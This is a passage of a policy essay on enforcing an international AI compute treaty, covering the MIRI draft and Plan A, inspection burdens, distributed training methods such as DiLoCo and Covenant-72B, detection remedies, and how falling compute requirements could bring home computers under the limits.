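The most important reply is that permitted uses would continue. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous progress while "preserving access to current, beneficial AI applications". Their draft can do this without separating risky training from safe training, the problem thedavidsj could not solve, because it bans every training run above 10^24 FLOP, whatever the model is for. Inspectors then need to find out how large a run is, which is much easier than finding out whether it is dangerous. Nuclear inspectors also measure material, where they can, rather than judge intentions.

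A limit on size is simple, but it would stop a large medical model as well as a dangerous one, whereas nuclear safeguards don't stop anyone from building more power plants. Scher and colleagues want exceptions for safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but each exception would require the kind of inspection that a size limit avoids. Somebody would have to look at the code and data to confirm that a project described as a self-driving car wasn't a general-purpose AI.

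Even a rule about size would involve some intrusion, because a company could disguise training as ordinary use. The power meters and slow network cables that researchers have proposed would expose almost nothing about users. Re-running a sample of chatbot answers would require companies to keep some people's questions, though software could do the checking without anyone reading them. If these methods work, "a large intrusion" overstates the effect on people who only use finished models. Nobody has yet shown that they would work against a determined government, and one expert's unsuccessful search for a method is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that none exists.

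The essay makes a stronger case about businesses and researchers who run their own programs on AI chips. A steel company never has to tell the IAEA how it uses its electricity, but a drug company that rents 10,000 H100s might have to declare each job and let inspectors test whether it was really designing molecules. The MIRI draft would expose even more of a developer's work during training. In both cases, people who don't want to build superintelligence would lose confidentiality because of what someone else might do with the same chips.

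The comparison also doesn't resolve the fear about concentrated power. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council but can't turn off its reactors, whereas Plan A would eventually give the American and Chinese governments an off switch for each other's data centers. None of the inspection programs described above gives a foreign government that kind of control over an industry, let alone one that so many other businesses depend on.

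Alexander answers on Astral Codex Ten that power would become concentrated anyway if one company won the race to build superintelligence. Plan A tries to spread power by making companies publish their research and giving other countries a share of computing power. In the scenario, by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. But he admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it. The comparison with Xanax factories can't settle this concern, because controlling the supply of Xanax doesn't give anyone political power.

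Governments have secrets to protect as well. Daley places AI data centers between missile silos and biotechnology. Satellites can see missile silos, which have only one purpose, while the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system, partly because governments couldn't agree on how to protect companies' secrets. AI data centers are easier to find than fermenters. But the same building may contain commercial products, scientific research and military projects, so an inspector checking for forbidden training could learn a great deal about all of them.

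Daley worries that better monitoring could make a treaty harder to agree on. A government that feared spying would release less information, and its rival would trust it less and ask for more access, which would increase the fear of spying. AI could make this worse by extracting secrets from records that had seemed harmless when a government handed them over. He suggests that inspection systems should let the inspected side verify what information leaves the building, and that the two countries should test such systems together before they negotiate. The cloth covers on New START's warheads let the inspected side do this, but no one has yet built an equivalent for a data center that both governments would trust.

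## Does training spread over many sites defeat inspection?

Inspectors can check only the data centers they know about, and the largest are the easiest to find. Supporters of a treaty have therefore relied on the fact that developers usually train powerful models on large numbers of chips in one place. Distributed training, which uses chips at several sites to train one model, could make this less common. Its effect on inspection would depend on who used it. A large company might link several giant data centers, a developer trying to avoid a treaty might use many small ones, and volunteers might pool their own computers, as they already do for some scientific projects.

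### One company with several giant sites

Large companies already train some models at more than one site, mainly because power companies would rather supply a few hundred megawatts in each of several places than several gigawatts in one. Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join data centers in different regions, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026).

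Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an extreme example in which a company builds 23 data centers of 300 to 800 megawatts each beside gas power plants in the eastern United States. Together the data centers draw 10 gigawatts and could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is 100 times as much compute as xAI used for Grok 4, the largest known run when Epoch AI published the example in October 2025.

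The 23 sites would have to combine their results about every five seconds, and each exchange could take only a quarter of a second. The public internet is far too slow, so the company would need 4,800 kilometers of its own fiber-optic cable, with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

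Inspectors could easily find these sites. By Epoch AI's figures, the smallest would hold about 110,000 modern Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s. That is three times the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, which researchers studied from satellite images. The cables might be harder to spot. Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that companies could use some of the unused fiber already in the ground, so there might be less digging to notice.

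The main change for inspectors would be adding up the work done at all 23 sites, because each would perform only part of the run. A rule that limited each data center separately would miss the total. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by limiting the whole run, wherever it takes place.

Epoch AI expects companies to keep choosing single large campuses when they can get enough power. Long-distance links add points of failure, and every site needs its own permits and skilled workers. A company with scattered sites would also be at a disadvantage if a better training method needed faster connections.

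### How training can work over slow connections

The 23-site example uses the standard training method, in which every site has a copy of the model and exchanges results with the others after each step. A large run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

An ordinary home connection can upload about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 with the standard method would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Each of about 235,000 updates would take eight days to send.

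In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, in which the sites exchange data much less often:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, often dozens or hundreds.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved from the starting point and sends that change to the others.
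4. The sites average the changes, apply the average to the starting model, and begin again from the result.

In its simplest form, the calculation for each parameter is:

new value = old value + average of (each site's value − old value)

If a parameter starts at 10 and three sites finish with 11, 12 and 16, the changes are 1, 2 and 6. Their average is 3, so all three sites start the next round with 13.

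This method weakens one of the MIRI draft's safeguards, the requirement to slow down the cables between servers in declared data centers. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, slow cables left the chips idle 98 percent of the time. If the servers exchanged data only once every 500 steps, idle time would fall to about 8 percent. Inspectors would then have to rely more on power measurements and on re-running samples of the declared work.

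Developers can also send less data each time. A site might send only its largest changes, rounded to very few digits, and add the remainder to its next update.

DiLoCo makes training less efficient because the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging several good models doesn't always produce a good one. Going from one site to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI calculates that if every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one site to reach the same quality. Nobody has tested the method on close to 10,000 sites.

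### What developers have trained this way

The largest finished training run over the public internet appears to be Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) described it in March in *Covenant-72B*. The table compares it with two other internet runs and with Grok 4. The FLOP figure for Orion-100B uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Total FLOP | Hardware |
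|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 servers |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants at once |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | About 7 × 10^20 | 48 chips in five data centers |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Not public | Not public | About 5 × 10^26 | Large data center |

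Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth as much compute as training Grok 4, and about half the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. Each participant trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results with the others, so the chips were working 94.5 percent of the time. Compression cut the data they had to send by a factor of more than 146.

On standard tests, Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way and released in 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on a broad test of academic knowledge, where Llama 2 scored 65.6, and 80.6 percent on a test of common sense, where Llama 2 scored 84.3. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of spreading out the training, but it shows that a scattered group could roughly match a model that was competitive less than three years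 earlier.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did. But each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together equal about 18 H100s. Every participant would therefore have exceeded the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and would have had to keep its chips in a declared facility. The project also depended on services that a government could have interrupted. A program chose which contributions to accept, and participants exchanged files through storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company.

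Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped training after about two days to save money, and it used less than 1/700 as much compute. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training ran at about 65 percent of the speed the same chips would have reached in one data center. The run was a test of the system and didn't produce a useful model.

In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan to train a much larger model in about four weeks on the network that had trained Covenant-72B. There is no public sign that anyone finished the run. Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions using a newer version of DiLoCo, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The model was as good as one trained in a single data center, and a failure at one site did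 not stop the others.

### How fast the gap could close

From 2020 to 2025, compute grew about 20-fold a year for the largest training runs over the internet and about fivefold a year for the largest runs of any kind. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030, because small groups would struggle to gather enough chips.

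Epoch AI estimated how far the networks could grow by comparing them with Folding@home and Bitcoin, which also pool many people's computers. Folding@home's volunteers simulate how proteins move. Bitcoin's miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data center of around one gigawatt. The comparisons suggest that the largest networks could become 30 to 3,000 times bigger. If they also trained for longer, they could train models using 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as they did in 2025.

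This growth matters more for the MIRI draft than for Plan A, which can tolerate a group that stays well behind the leading companies. The draft sets a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP, only about twice the existing record for internet training. At 20-fold growth a year, the record would have passed that limit about three months after Covenant-72B. No finished run of that size seems to have appeared in the nine months since, so growth may have slowed.

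Epoch AI concludes from this that if governments can inspect only large data centers, they can't enforce limits on models small enough to train elsewhere. The largest models that can be trained elsewhere will keep getting bigger as methods and chips improve.

### Could volunteers do it at home?

At its peak in 2020, Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips and could perform 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, it could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, 20 times the MIRI draft's limit and about what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. But Kryś and colleagues caution against reading too much into the comparison, because training an AI model is a very different kind of calculation. Folding@home's volunteers could work on separate pieces of a problem without exchanging much data.

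Memory is another obstacle. With DiLoCo, each participant normally needs enough memory to train a whole copy of the model, which a home computer has only for small models. Developers can instead divide the model, so that each computer handles a few layers and passes the results to the next. This needs much more communication, since a training step can't finish until the data has gone through every layer. The startup Pluralis Research has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers this way, and Orion-100B used the same general approach. But Orion-100B's 48 chips were all in data centers, and its developers list home computers as a future goal.

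Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. In a later analysis, Epoch AI was more optimistic about the technology but still didn't expect volunteers to gather enough computing power to match the leading companies.

A volunteer project also has to advertise for members, which makes it hard to keep secret. If it has organizers, governments could order them to stop. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised" for training with no central coordinator. They worry about what they call the "no off-switch" problem, in which the other computers in such a network can carry on and accept a replacement when one leaves. No project was fully decentralized when they wrote in 2025, though some were trying to be.

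If a network like that ever became capable enough to matter, officials might have to search for the people taking part. This would be much closer to the surveillance that critics fear than visiting a data center would be. At present, the need for expensive chips makes it unlikely. (Whether a single home computer could eventually be powerful enough is a separate question.)

### Many small data centers

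A determined, well-funded developer with many small sites is the hardest case for inspectors. It could use proper AI chips, unlike most volunteers, but wouldn't need a building that stood out in satellite images.

MIRI studied this weakness in its own proposal. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026), Rahman concluded that developers could exceed the proposed limits, including those in the draft, by splitting training among sites too small to fall under any proposed reporting rule, though this would cost more.

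The conclusion comes from a computer model, and no one has carried out a run like this. Rahman based the formulas on experiments with AI models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies. The largest cases in the study involve models 10 to 300 times bigger and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding reliable but says the exact numbers are very uncertain for runs above 10^26 FLOP.

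Some assumptions favor the developer. Rahman supposes that the developer has enough good training data, that every site finishes its work on time, and that training can continue for about two years, though the chance of getting caught would grow every month. Other assumptions are cautious. For example, Rahman's model originally used 16-fold data compression, and Covenant-72B achieved about nine times that with little loss of quality. The draft's 10^24 limit is only about twice the compute used for Covenant-72B, so estimates at that limit involve much less guesswork than those at the top of the range.

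### Which remedies would burden the public?

Rahman also rated six ways to prevent or detect this kind of training, assuming that governments actually implement each one. "Burden" means the burden on people who aren't doing anything forbidden.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
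| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for undeclared clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Rahman rejects internet speed caps and traffic monitoring, the two measures that would affect nearly everyone. Officials couldn't audit every internet customer, so a speed cap strict enough to interfere with training would also have to slow down ordinary homes and offices. Monitoring would achieve very little because most traffic is encrypted, so officials would have to guess from how much data people were sending and where. "Medium" seems too low a rating for the burden of monitoring, since a record of whom people connect to can reveal a lot about their lives even if nobody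 reads the messages.

Kryś and colleagues are a little more hopeful about a narrower kind of monitoring. A cloud company could measure how much data a customer's rented chips exchange with other locations and compare its findings with other cloud companies. This would help if a developer had split one training run among several providers. It would cover only the customers of AI data centers, not everyone with an internet connection, but the companies would have to share information about who was renting what.

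The other four measures mostly concern chips and the people who work with them. A registry that covers most of the world's chip supply is especially useful here because distributed training is inefficient. A developer who spreads out a run needs more chips in total, and so has more to hide. Checks on chips' locations would help find the sites, and officials would notice if a large number of chips stopped responding.

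Old chips are the weak point because many can't support location checks, and newer training methods let developers combine different kinds of chips in one run. The MIRI draft leaves small sets of older chips off its register, and distributed training makes that exemption riskier. Ending the exemption would mean registering much smaller owners, such as a university laboratory with a single server. They could fill in a form once or twice a year without much burden, but the system would then cover far more than a few hundred large data centers.

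Whistleblower programs become more useful as the number of sites grows, because people have to buy, install and repair the equipment at each site, and any of them could report it. Rahman would offer rewards for reporting forbidden training, like those in the Senate's chip-smuggling bill. The MIRI draft does not include rewards.

MIRI's two publications also differ on whether whistleblowers can expose a government's own secret project. Rahman rates whistleblower programs "low" against governments because one country can't easily reach or protect insiders in another. Scher and colleagues, who would offer asylum, rate them very useful. The disagreement may be about whether an insider could get out safely, which no reward can guarantee.

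Challenge inspections could work well against scattered sites, since the records and equipment at one might lead inspectors to the rest. But with some new methods, training continues when a few sites drop out, so Rahman recommends coordinated inspections of all the suspected sites. A single large operation could use up all 20 inspections the draft allows each year.

Rahman also recommends ordinary financial investigation, which isn't among the rated measures. Banks already look for customers who break a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and investigators could look for companies that split up their chip purchases in the same way. This would work best against private companies in market economies, since a government could pay for its own project in secret.

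Rahman concludes that these measures together would let governments enforce AI rules "without loopholes". The ratings don't support a claim that strong, because none of the measures is rated above "medium" against a government, and Rahman admits that no single one would defeat a determined state. The ratings are also the judgments of one researcher at an organization that wants a treaty. They do support the narrower claim that the measures most useful against private groups don't involve monitoring the general public.

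### Adding memory to the definition

The proposed memory limit would change what counts as a covered cluster. The MIRI draft measures a cluster only by how fast its chips can calculate. In distributed training, each site's memory matters too, because it determines how large a model the site can hold. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the draft's limit on speed and still hold an unexpectedly large model.

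Rahman would require owners to declare any cluster with more computing power or more high-bandwidth memory than 16 H100s. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes.

Rahman estimates that this would reduce the largest model an undeclared site could hold by about 60 percent. A developer would have to accept a worse model or divide a larger one among several sites, which is slow and inefficient. Matching the original quality would take about five times as many sites, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50 percent more. That wouldn't stop a rich developer, but each extra site would need more workers and purchases, giving people more chances to notice.

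The memory limit would affect few other people. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, half the limit, and the graphics cards used for games and films have a different type of memory that wouldn't count. Nvidia's B200 chips each have more than twice as much memory as an H100, so a server with eight of them would exceed the limit. But it would also exceed the draft's existing limit on computing power, so its owner would have to declare it anyway.

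### Are limits on compute still worth having?

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional in late 2024, AI policy writer Dean Ball used distributed training as an argument against compute limits. He already thought such limits would work less well over time. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit applies to more and more small companies, but if governments raise it, better methods soon let developers build dangerous models below the new one. Distributed training also lets developers get around a rule that requires cloud companies to identify customers above a certain size, by keeping each part of a run below that size.

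Ball didn't know whether developers could split a run among data centers with different owners or combine different kinds of chips, and he thought training on millions of home computers was unlikely. Since then, Covenant-72B has shown that separate owners can work together on a run, and researchers have mixed different chips in one run. Ball also predicted steady progress because so many people wanted it: large companies were short of power, universities and startups wanted to share their chips, and Chinese developers needed to make the most of their few chips.

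European governments now have a similar reason to spread training over several sites. In the RAND report *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) find that Europe has less than a tenth of the AI computing capacity of the United States, mostly in clusters too small to train a leading model alone. They recommend preparing power and fiber networks so that these clusters can work together. If governments follow this advice, inspectors won't be able to treat training across several sites as suspicious in itself.

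Ball's larger worry was that trying to control AI would turn into something like the war on drugs, with developers moving out of sight and governments having less control than before. This objection is separate from the one about surveillance but connected to it, because if developers did go underground, governments would be tempted to search more widely for them.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, told Transformer in 2025 that fears about training spread over many sites were overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned enough chips to train a leading model, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' purchases, and cloud companies could share information about their largest customers. According to the article, a secret network would also need large, easily noticed fiber-optic construction.

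Kryś and colleagues agree that controls on chips, including export controls, will still matter. DiLoCo changes how developers can arrange their chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. The largest companies should also stay ahead, since they can adopt any improvement that smaller groups discover. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on chips' memory and the connections inside servers, since developers can't replace those with slow internet links.

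This reply is convincing for the most powerful models, which still take more chips than anyone could easily buy in secret. It's less convincing for a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, because far more than a dozen companies have enough chips for that. The argument about fiber also no longer holds at this scale, since Covenant-72B's participants exchanged data at no more than 500 megabits a second, which many homes can get. A treaty with a low limit would therefore need a thorough chip registry, while one aimed at the leading companies could work with much less.

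Reinforcement learning could make even large runs easier to spread out. Most of the work is generating answers for a program to grade, and separate sites can do that with little contact. Prime Intellect, a startup, used more than 800 contributors' machines to train a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025, although later tests suggested it was worse than the model it started from. The MIRI draft sets a stricter limit, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of an existing model, but a developer who started with an open-weight model would need far fewer chips to exceed that limit than to train a new model from scratch.

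## Would the limits eventually reach ordinary computers?

No single home computer today could cross the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That range fits a good gaming computer better than a basic laptop, and reaching the limit would take 48 to 160 such computers. But the treaty might have to last for decades, and a limit that is safe in 2026 may be too high by 2030.

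### Why a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI models can do. They limit computing power instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. This works only while a given amount of compute produces roughly the same abilities.

Algorithmic progress changes that, because better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures both how much less compute developers need each year for a given capability and how much more capability they get from a given amount of compute. Under a treaty with a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP, the best model anyone could legally train would therefore keep improving.

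Computing power also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the same money buys about 1.3 times as much each year. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the annual fall in price at 30 percent, which means the same money buys about 1.4 times as much. Cheaper chips let more people afford a dangerous number of H100-equivalents, though they don't change what that number is.

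The two effects multiply, so if methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, the cost of the hardware needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 every year. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Hardware that could train an equally capable model in the same time would cost about $128,000 a year later, $33,000 after two years and $8,400 after three, an amount some people already spend on a home computer.

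### How far the limit would have to fall

The MIRI draft takes its threefold rate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. To stop the models that people could train on undeclared chips from getting better, governments would have to lower the limit at the same rate:

limit after *n* years = 16 ÷ 3^*n*

The limit would be about 5 H100-equivalents after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. After three and a half years it would fall to a third of an H100, about the computing power of a good gaming computer now. If home computers also became 1.3 times faster each year, the best of them would reach the limit in a little under three years.

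The limits on training runs would have to fall too. After three years, the ban would start at 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 10^24, and developers would need approval above 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 10^22. A computer with a third of an H100's speed could complete a run of 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP in 13 days. A hobbyist who wanted to do a larger run would need written approval from the treaty inspectors.

The threefold rate is rounded up slightly from 2.7-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the original result, which is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. At 2.7-fold a year, the limit would be 0.8 H100-equivalents after three years instead of 0.6. The uncertainty matters more than the rounding, since the study's 95 percent interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months,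 which is equivalent to a yearly rate between about 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

### Newer estimates of the rate

Several later estimates are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three, with halving times of 6, 7.5 and 8 months. The fastest is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that methods were improving about fourfold a year in 2025.

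MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures, based on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined index of AI tests, the author took the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold each year. In an average weighted toward the lines the author trusted most, it fell about 60-fold.

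One reason for the difference is that the new analysis includes post-training, the further training developers do after a model has learned from its main body of text. Ho and colleagues concentrated on the earlier stage. The new analysis also measures how few resources later developers need to match an ability already achieved. That is the relevant measure if the worry is that small groups will reproduce what large companies did a few years before.

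A commenter on the full post thought the result was too high, because newer developers may tune their models to the tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also do more reasoning when they answer, so some of the compute saved in training may be used later to run them. The author's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

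With estimates this far apart, the limit could reach home computers in less than a year or in more than five:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Limit after 1 year (H100-equivalents) | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach a third of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5.6 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.5 years |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 0.27 | 0.004 | 0.00007 | 11 months |

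These figures ignore improvements in home computers. At 20-fold or faster, the limit would fall to the level of a gaming computer before the draft's two-year deadline for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. The rule would then cover some home computers while inspectors were still looking for the clusters it originally covered.

Nobody knows yet which row is right. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates the rate at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but changing some of the statistical assumptions could move some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The rate could also rise as AI takes over more of the research, or fall if a treaty restricted that research.

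### Do the gains carry over to small machines?

A method that greatly improves a large training run may do little for a small one. Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient over ten years. But according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the gain for a small run of 10^16 FLOP might have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better hardware over the same period.

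At 2023 levels of compute, 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's chatbots use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

A 20-fold gain over ten years is about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, the limit would take almost 13 years to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to a third of one. But 10^16 FLOP is a tiny amount of training that an H100 can do in about ten seconds. A good gaming computer could perform about 10^22 FLOP in a year, a million times as much. At that scale, the yearly gain is probably between 1.35-fold and threefold, so the finding suggests that the threefold figure is pessimistic for home computers, but it doesn't show that progress there is slow.

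Discovering the best methods may also require large computers. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers at the University of Chicago report that the biggest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A treaty that stopped large runs might therefore slow the search for better methods, even if nobody checked what researchers were working on. It would do nothing about methods that companies had already discovered.

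Better data could spread more easily. Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress may come from data quality rather than new algorithms. Anyone can copy a data set, so someone with a few chips might benefit from data that a large company spent a lot of money preparing.

### What MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues accept much of the critics' argument. They write that if compute requirements keep falling threefold a year, any "non-draconian verification regime" could last only a few years, because widely owned computers would eventually become dangerous. They give this as a reason to restrict research as well as chips.

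*The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who made the police-state objection in 2023.) The paper rates the spread of chips as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Even if governments collected the hardware, people would still know the published methods.

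Sudden improvements are also a concern in the draft, because they might come with little warning. It cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another advance that large would mean cutting the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 2.2. The head of the treaty's inspecting agency could make that cut immediately, but it would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Finding all the chips covered by the new limit would take much longer.

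A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions to Plan A argues that such jumps are rare, at least ones that work with far less compute than the leading companies use. The transformer partly supports this, since its advantage is much smaller in small training runs. But a single exception could defeat a treaty meant to prevent every dangerous model.

The limit itself also leaves some room for error. The arithmetic above assumes that capability stays at the level 16 H100-equivalents could reach when the treaty began, which Scher and colleagues chose because they thought it was safely below the point of danger. Existing models, such as Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, have used far more compute without causing a catastrophe.

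A gaming computer that can perform 10^22 FLOP in a year would need training methods about 50,000 times more efficient than those of 2025 to train a model as capable as Grok 4 in that time. That improvement would take almost ten years if efficiency tripled each year, or about three and a half years if it rose 20-fold each year. The computer would also need more memory than today's gaming computers have.

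A home computer would therefore not become dangerous as soon as the falling limit reached it. How long the margin would last depends on how much compute superintelligence requires, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than discover the dangerous level by exceeding it. Governments willing to accept more risk could leave the limit unchanged for longer, which would keep ordinary computers outside the rules for longer.

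### Why Plan A gives a more reassuring answer

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports a very different estimate from Plan A. To train one frontier model on consumer hardware, someone would have to link about 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, or 400 to 800 million devices if there are about 8 billion in total. Alexander can barely imagine the Chinese government organizing this, and says it could not do so in secret.

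The essay doesn't give the size of the training run, but a rough calculation suggests the estimate is reasonable. For 400 million devices to match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days, each would have to average about 1.4 × 10^11 operations a second, roughly 1/7,000 of an H100's speed. Many phones are faster than that. But newer frontier models may need more compute, and slow connections between the devices would waste much of their computing power.

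The answers differ because MIRI's is about when ordinary computers could reach a fixed level of ability, while Plan A's is about what it would take to match the best models, which keep improving for most of the scenario. The legal data centers also grow. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, quotes an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. That is more than 150 times the estimated world total in September 2026, and as much computing power as 15 to 50 billion good gaming computers. Better methods would help the leading companies as well as any cheater, so someone using home computers would remain far behind.

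If the target is a fixed level of capability, Plan A's estimate shrinks in the same way as MIRI's limit. Suppose it takes 400 million devices to train a model as good as the best of 2026. If efficiency tripled each year, it would take about 15 million after three years and 7,000 after ten. Supporters of Plan A could answer that a 2026-level model would matter much less by 2036, because governments and companies would have far more capable AI to defend against it. That answer wouldn't work for the MIRI draft, which would ban anyone from building the more capable AI.

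Plan A would face the same difficulty once the two governments capped the best models at the level of top human experts. If the cap lasted five years and methods kept improving threefold a year, the compute needed to match those models would fall by a factor of 243. Other groups could learn the methods from the research that companies would have to publish. The plan's measures to slow algorithmic progress would matter most during this period.

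### Taxing or redesigning consumer chips

Plan A includes a fallback in case consumer hardware becomes much more plentiful. If AI caused very fast economic growth, factories might make so many phones and laptops that someone could secretly collect the computing power of 5 to 10 percent of today's devices. Alexander says that at current growth rates, consumer computing power would not double until the mid-2030s.

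If production seemed likely to reach about that level, governments could choose between two measures or combine them:

- **Cap-and-trade.** Governments would limit total production and make manufacturers hold permits, which they could buy and sell. Buyers would notice this mainly as a higher price.
- **Redesigned chips.** Manufacturers would change consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI. Governments would not limit the production of these chips.

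Alexander expects any tax to be brief and to hold demand at about its 2034 level until the new chips are ready. Nobody would need a license for a laptop or have to give up an old one.

The price increase might not be small. Plan A would also use permits to limit robot production, and *Plan A by AI 2040* gives a price of about $200,000 per robot permit in 2032. A phone permit would presumably cost far less, but permits can become expensive when production is capped in a fast-growing economy. The cap would be easier to defend on privacy, because officials would have to count what factories produced but wouldn't need to know who bought each phone or how they used it.

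Redesigning the chips to limit AI training would be hard. Keep the Future Human, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, points out that most modern phones and some laptops already have hardware that accepts only approved operating systems. But checking whether a company has approved a program is fairly simple, while recognizing AI training is not. Training uses much the same arithmetic as running a finished model, which many people will want their phones to do, so a chip that was bad at this arithmetic would be bad at both. Designers might instead restrict memory or the connections between chips, which matter more for training.

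A lock of this kind would not be surveillance if it sent no information to anyone. It would still be a loss of freedom, because manufacturers or governments would decide what people could do with their own computers. People who run powerful servers at home would probably notice it first.

Neither measure would solve the problem that worries MIRI. Both control how many new capable devices factories make, but billions of older ones would still work, and better methods would make each of them more useful for training. The fallback could keep a cheater from catching up with an advancing frontier, but not from eventually reaching a fixed level of capability.

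### Would regulators keep expanding the rules?

In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) argues that regulators might begin with specialized chips and data centers, but falling costs would soon force them to monitor more and more of the world's other computers. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years (range 3-fold to 30-fold), so the number of countries and companies that can afford powerful AI is rising quickly.

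Hanson doubts the expansion would stop there. He sees no clear line between AI and other software and observes that regulators often widen their scope even when technology and public opinion stay the same. An AI agency could end up controlling most software and hardware.

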